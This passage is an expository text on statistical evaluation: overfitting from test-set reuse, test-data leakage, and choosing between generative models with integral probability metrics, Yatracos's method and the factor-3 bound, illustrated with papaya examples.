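Researchers have proposed several explanations for why reuse did so little harm. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that the attacks are harder when there are many possible labels. Another explanation is that the models have short descriptions. Suppose someone who knows the field but has seen no test scores could reconstruct a model from b bits of instructions. The model is then on a list of 2ᵇ models fixed in advance. With 50,000 test examples and b = 100, the union bound gives a gap of at most 2.7 points, however many models were tested before it. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* estimates overfitting this way, and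 *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that do machine-learning research.

More recent work has found limits to this reassurance. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined records of automated searches for good training settings and found that about 40% ended with a worse model than one the search had already found. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that when a benchmark reports enough criteria, its test set must grow in proportion to √k to keep track of the best results among k adaptive submissions. The paper reports successful attacks on four language-model benchmarks but leaves open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not isolated the case in which developers tune every model in a comparison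 on the test set.

An easy precaution is to keep several test sets and, after each round of comparisons, use that round's set only for development, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends.

Test items that leak into the training data are a more serious problem. A score reveals a few bits about the test set, but a model trained on the items may have memorised their answers. The model is then not independent of the test data, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply even if nobody has looked at a score. If a model would get 60% of new questions right but has memorised the 30% of test questions that were in its training data, it will score about 72%. On a larger test with the same share of leaked questions, it would still score about 72%, with less random error.

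### Judging a generator

The obvious way to score a classifier is by its true risk, but it is less obvious how to score a *generative model*, which produces new objects such as texts or images. Suppose two companies each sell the newcomer a program that generates descriptions of typical papayas. The programs are probability distributions, Q₁ and Q₂, and the better one is closer to the true distribution P of papayas on the island.

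One way to measure closeness is to choose a class F of test functions with values between 0 and 1, such as "1 if the papaya is soft, 0 if not". Write P(f) for the average of f under P. The distance is the largest difference in average that any test in the class reveals:

d(P, Q) = sup over f in F of |P(f) − Q(f)|.

Mathematicians call this an *integral probability metric*. If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the metric is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. If F contains only functions that change gradually, it is a version of the *Wasserstein distance*.

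*A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) calls a distance d *estimable* if, for any desired accuracy, there is a sample size that is large enough to determine d(P, Q) from a sample of P, whatever P and Q are. The calculation assumes that the averages under Q are known, since anyone can run the program as often as necessary.

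If F has uniform convergence, the distance d(P, Q) can be estimated from a sample. Let P̂ be the distribution that gives equal weight to each sampled papaya. By the triangle inequality, d(P̂, Q) differs from d(P, Q) by at most d(P, P̂), which is the largest gap between a sample average and a true average over the functions in F. For the tests "is the softness at most a?", with every value of a allowed, 10,000 papayas are enough to estimate the distance to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, the same accuracy as for a single test.

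Total variation is different, because a large sample can fail to show whether it is 0 or 1/2. Suppose 40 yes-or-no features describe about a trillion types of papaya, and Q makes them all equally common. P either equals Q, which makes the distance 0, or is spread evenly over a random half of the types, which makes it 1/2. In both cases, a sample of 10,000 papayas has a probability above 99.99% of containing no type twice, and it then looks like a random selection of different types. The newcomer can't tell whether the program is perfect or gives half its probability to papayas that don't exist.

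### Choosing without measuring

Even then, the newcomer can make a useful choice between two programs, using a method that goes back to Yannis Yatracos in 1985. Before looking at any papayas, the newcomer finds the test f on which the two programs differ most, so that |Q₁(f) − Q₂(f)| = d(Q₁, Q₂). For total variation, f is 1 on the objects that Q₁ makes more likely than Q₂ does, and 0 elsewhere. The newcomer then computes the average a of f on the sample and chooses the program whose own average of f is closer to a.

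Only one test is involved, so Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that a is probably within ε of P(f), however rich F is. Suppose the rule chooses Q₁. Then a is at least as close to Q₁(f) as to Q₂(f), so

d(Q₁, Q₂) ≤ |Q₁(f) − a| + |a − Q₂(f)| ≤ 2|a − Q₂(f)| ≤ 2d(P, Q₂) + 2ε.

The triangle inequality now gives

d(P, Q₁) ≤ d(P, Q₂) + d(Q₂, Q₁) ≤ 3d(P, Q₂) + 2ε.

The chosen program's distance from the truth is therefore at most three times the other's, plus 2ε. With 10,000 papayas and 95% confidence, 2ε is about 0.027. If no test attains the largest difference exactly, using one that comes very close adds only a tiny error.

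No rule that must choose one of the two programs can guarantee a factor smaller than 3. *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (Bousquet, Kane and Moran, 2019) proves this for total variation. The proof works by hiding the difference between the two programs in details that a sample can't reveal.

Suppose half of the trillion types are soft and half are firm. Program Q₁ makes 45% of papayas soft and Q₂ makes 55% soft, and each spreads its probability evenly over the soft types and evenly over the firm types. The true distribution P is the same as Q₂, except that a random eleventh of the soft types never occur and their total probability, 0.05, goes to a random 1% of the firm types. Under P, half of all papayas are soft. The distance from P to Q₂ is 0.05, but the distance from P to Q₁ is about 0.14, or 2.8 times as much.

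In the mirror-image case, which starts from Q₁ and swaps soft and firm, Q₁ is the closer program. In both cases the sample is about half soft and almost certainly contains no type twice, so the two cases look the same. Any rule the newcomer uses will therefore choose the worse program with probability close to 1/2 or more in at least one of them. The ratio gets closer to 3 as the two programs become more alike.

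As in classification, the newcomer can do better by returning something outside the list it was given, here a third program that runs Q₁ or Q₂ at random each time. In both cases the third program's distance from P is about 0.095, 1.9 times that of the better of Q₁ and Q₂. Bousquet, Kane and Moran proved that a learner free to return any distribution can always achieve a factor of 2, and that no smaller factor can be guaranteed.

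### A dichotomy

The framework paper showed that no class of two-valued tests, however undemanding, has a best factor between 1 and 3. If F has finite VC dimension, the distance is estimable, and if not, the best factor is exactly 3. In May 2026 Aiyer and colleagues extended this to all bounded tests. The distance is then estimable exactly when the fat-shattering dimension of F is finite at every gap, and otherwise the best factor is again 3.

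The proof for real-valued tests needed the new theorem about uniform convergence at the exact scale because the older theorems were too weak. Hiding the better program, as in the example, requires many groups of objects whose averages no test can separate by much more than the critical gap, even though the tests can shatter the objects at nearly that gap.

The dichotomy does not determine how large a sample has to be. On a finite domain with N objects, every bounded distance can be estimated from about N/ε² examples, but for a trillion types and ε = 0.05 that is more than 400 trillion papayas. For any fixed list of rates, some estimable distance requires a sample that grows faster than all of them. It is an open question how the required sample size on a finite domain changes as the factor falls from 3 to 1.

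### What a ranking can support

The guarantee is most useful when at least one candidate is good. If the better program is at distance 0.01, the chosen one is probably within 0.06. If the better one is at 0.40, the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. The newcomer can't tell from the rule which case holds. One test can show that a program is bad, since |P(f) − Q(f)| is a lower bound on its distance. But if the distance isn't estimable, passing that test doesn't show that the program is good.

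Winning a comparison does not show that a program is the better of the two. The factor of 3 can also build up along a chain. If A beats B and B beats C, the two results guarantee only that A is at most nine times as far from the truth as C, apart from the error terms. Yatracos's method keeps the factor at 3 for a whole list by comparing the candidates on all the pairwise tests together. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list.

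Many language-model rankings instead use *perplexity*, which depends on the average of −ln Q(x) over the test data. This average has no upper limit, so a rare event can determine it. Aiyer and colleagues show that no method can reliably compare models by the corresponding distance, the relative entropy of P from Q, even within a constant factor. Two models may differ only on events too rare to appear in the test data, yet one model may give such an event so little probability that the model's expected loss is very large.

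Perplexity can disagree with total variation even when the sample is large. Suppose one program gives half its probability to papayas that don't exist and is otherwise accurate. Its total variation distance is 0.5, and its excess loss (average loss above the minimum) is ln 2, or 0.69. Another program is accurate except that it gives a probability of 10⁻⁴³ to a type that makes up 1% of papayas. Its distance is only 0.01, but its excess loss is about 0.93, so the first program has the lower perplexity. Which fault matters more depends on what the program is for. Perplexity does rank models reliably by total variation if one candidate's probabilities are all very close to the true ones.

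Conclusions are firmest when they rest on a few tests with bounded scores, such as whether generated code runs correctly, chosen before anyone sees the data. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then give a margin of error for each result, and if two models differ by more than their combined margins, the difference is probably real. The ranking holds only for those tests and the distribution the examples came from. If developers use the results to improve their models, the next comparison needs fresh data.
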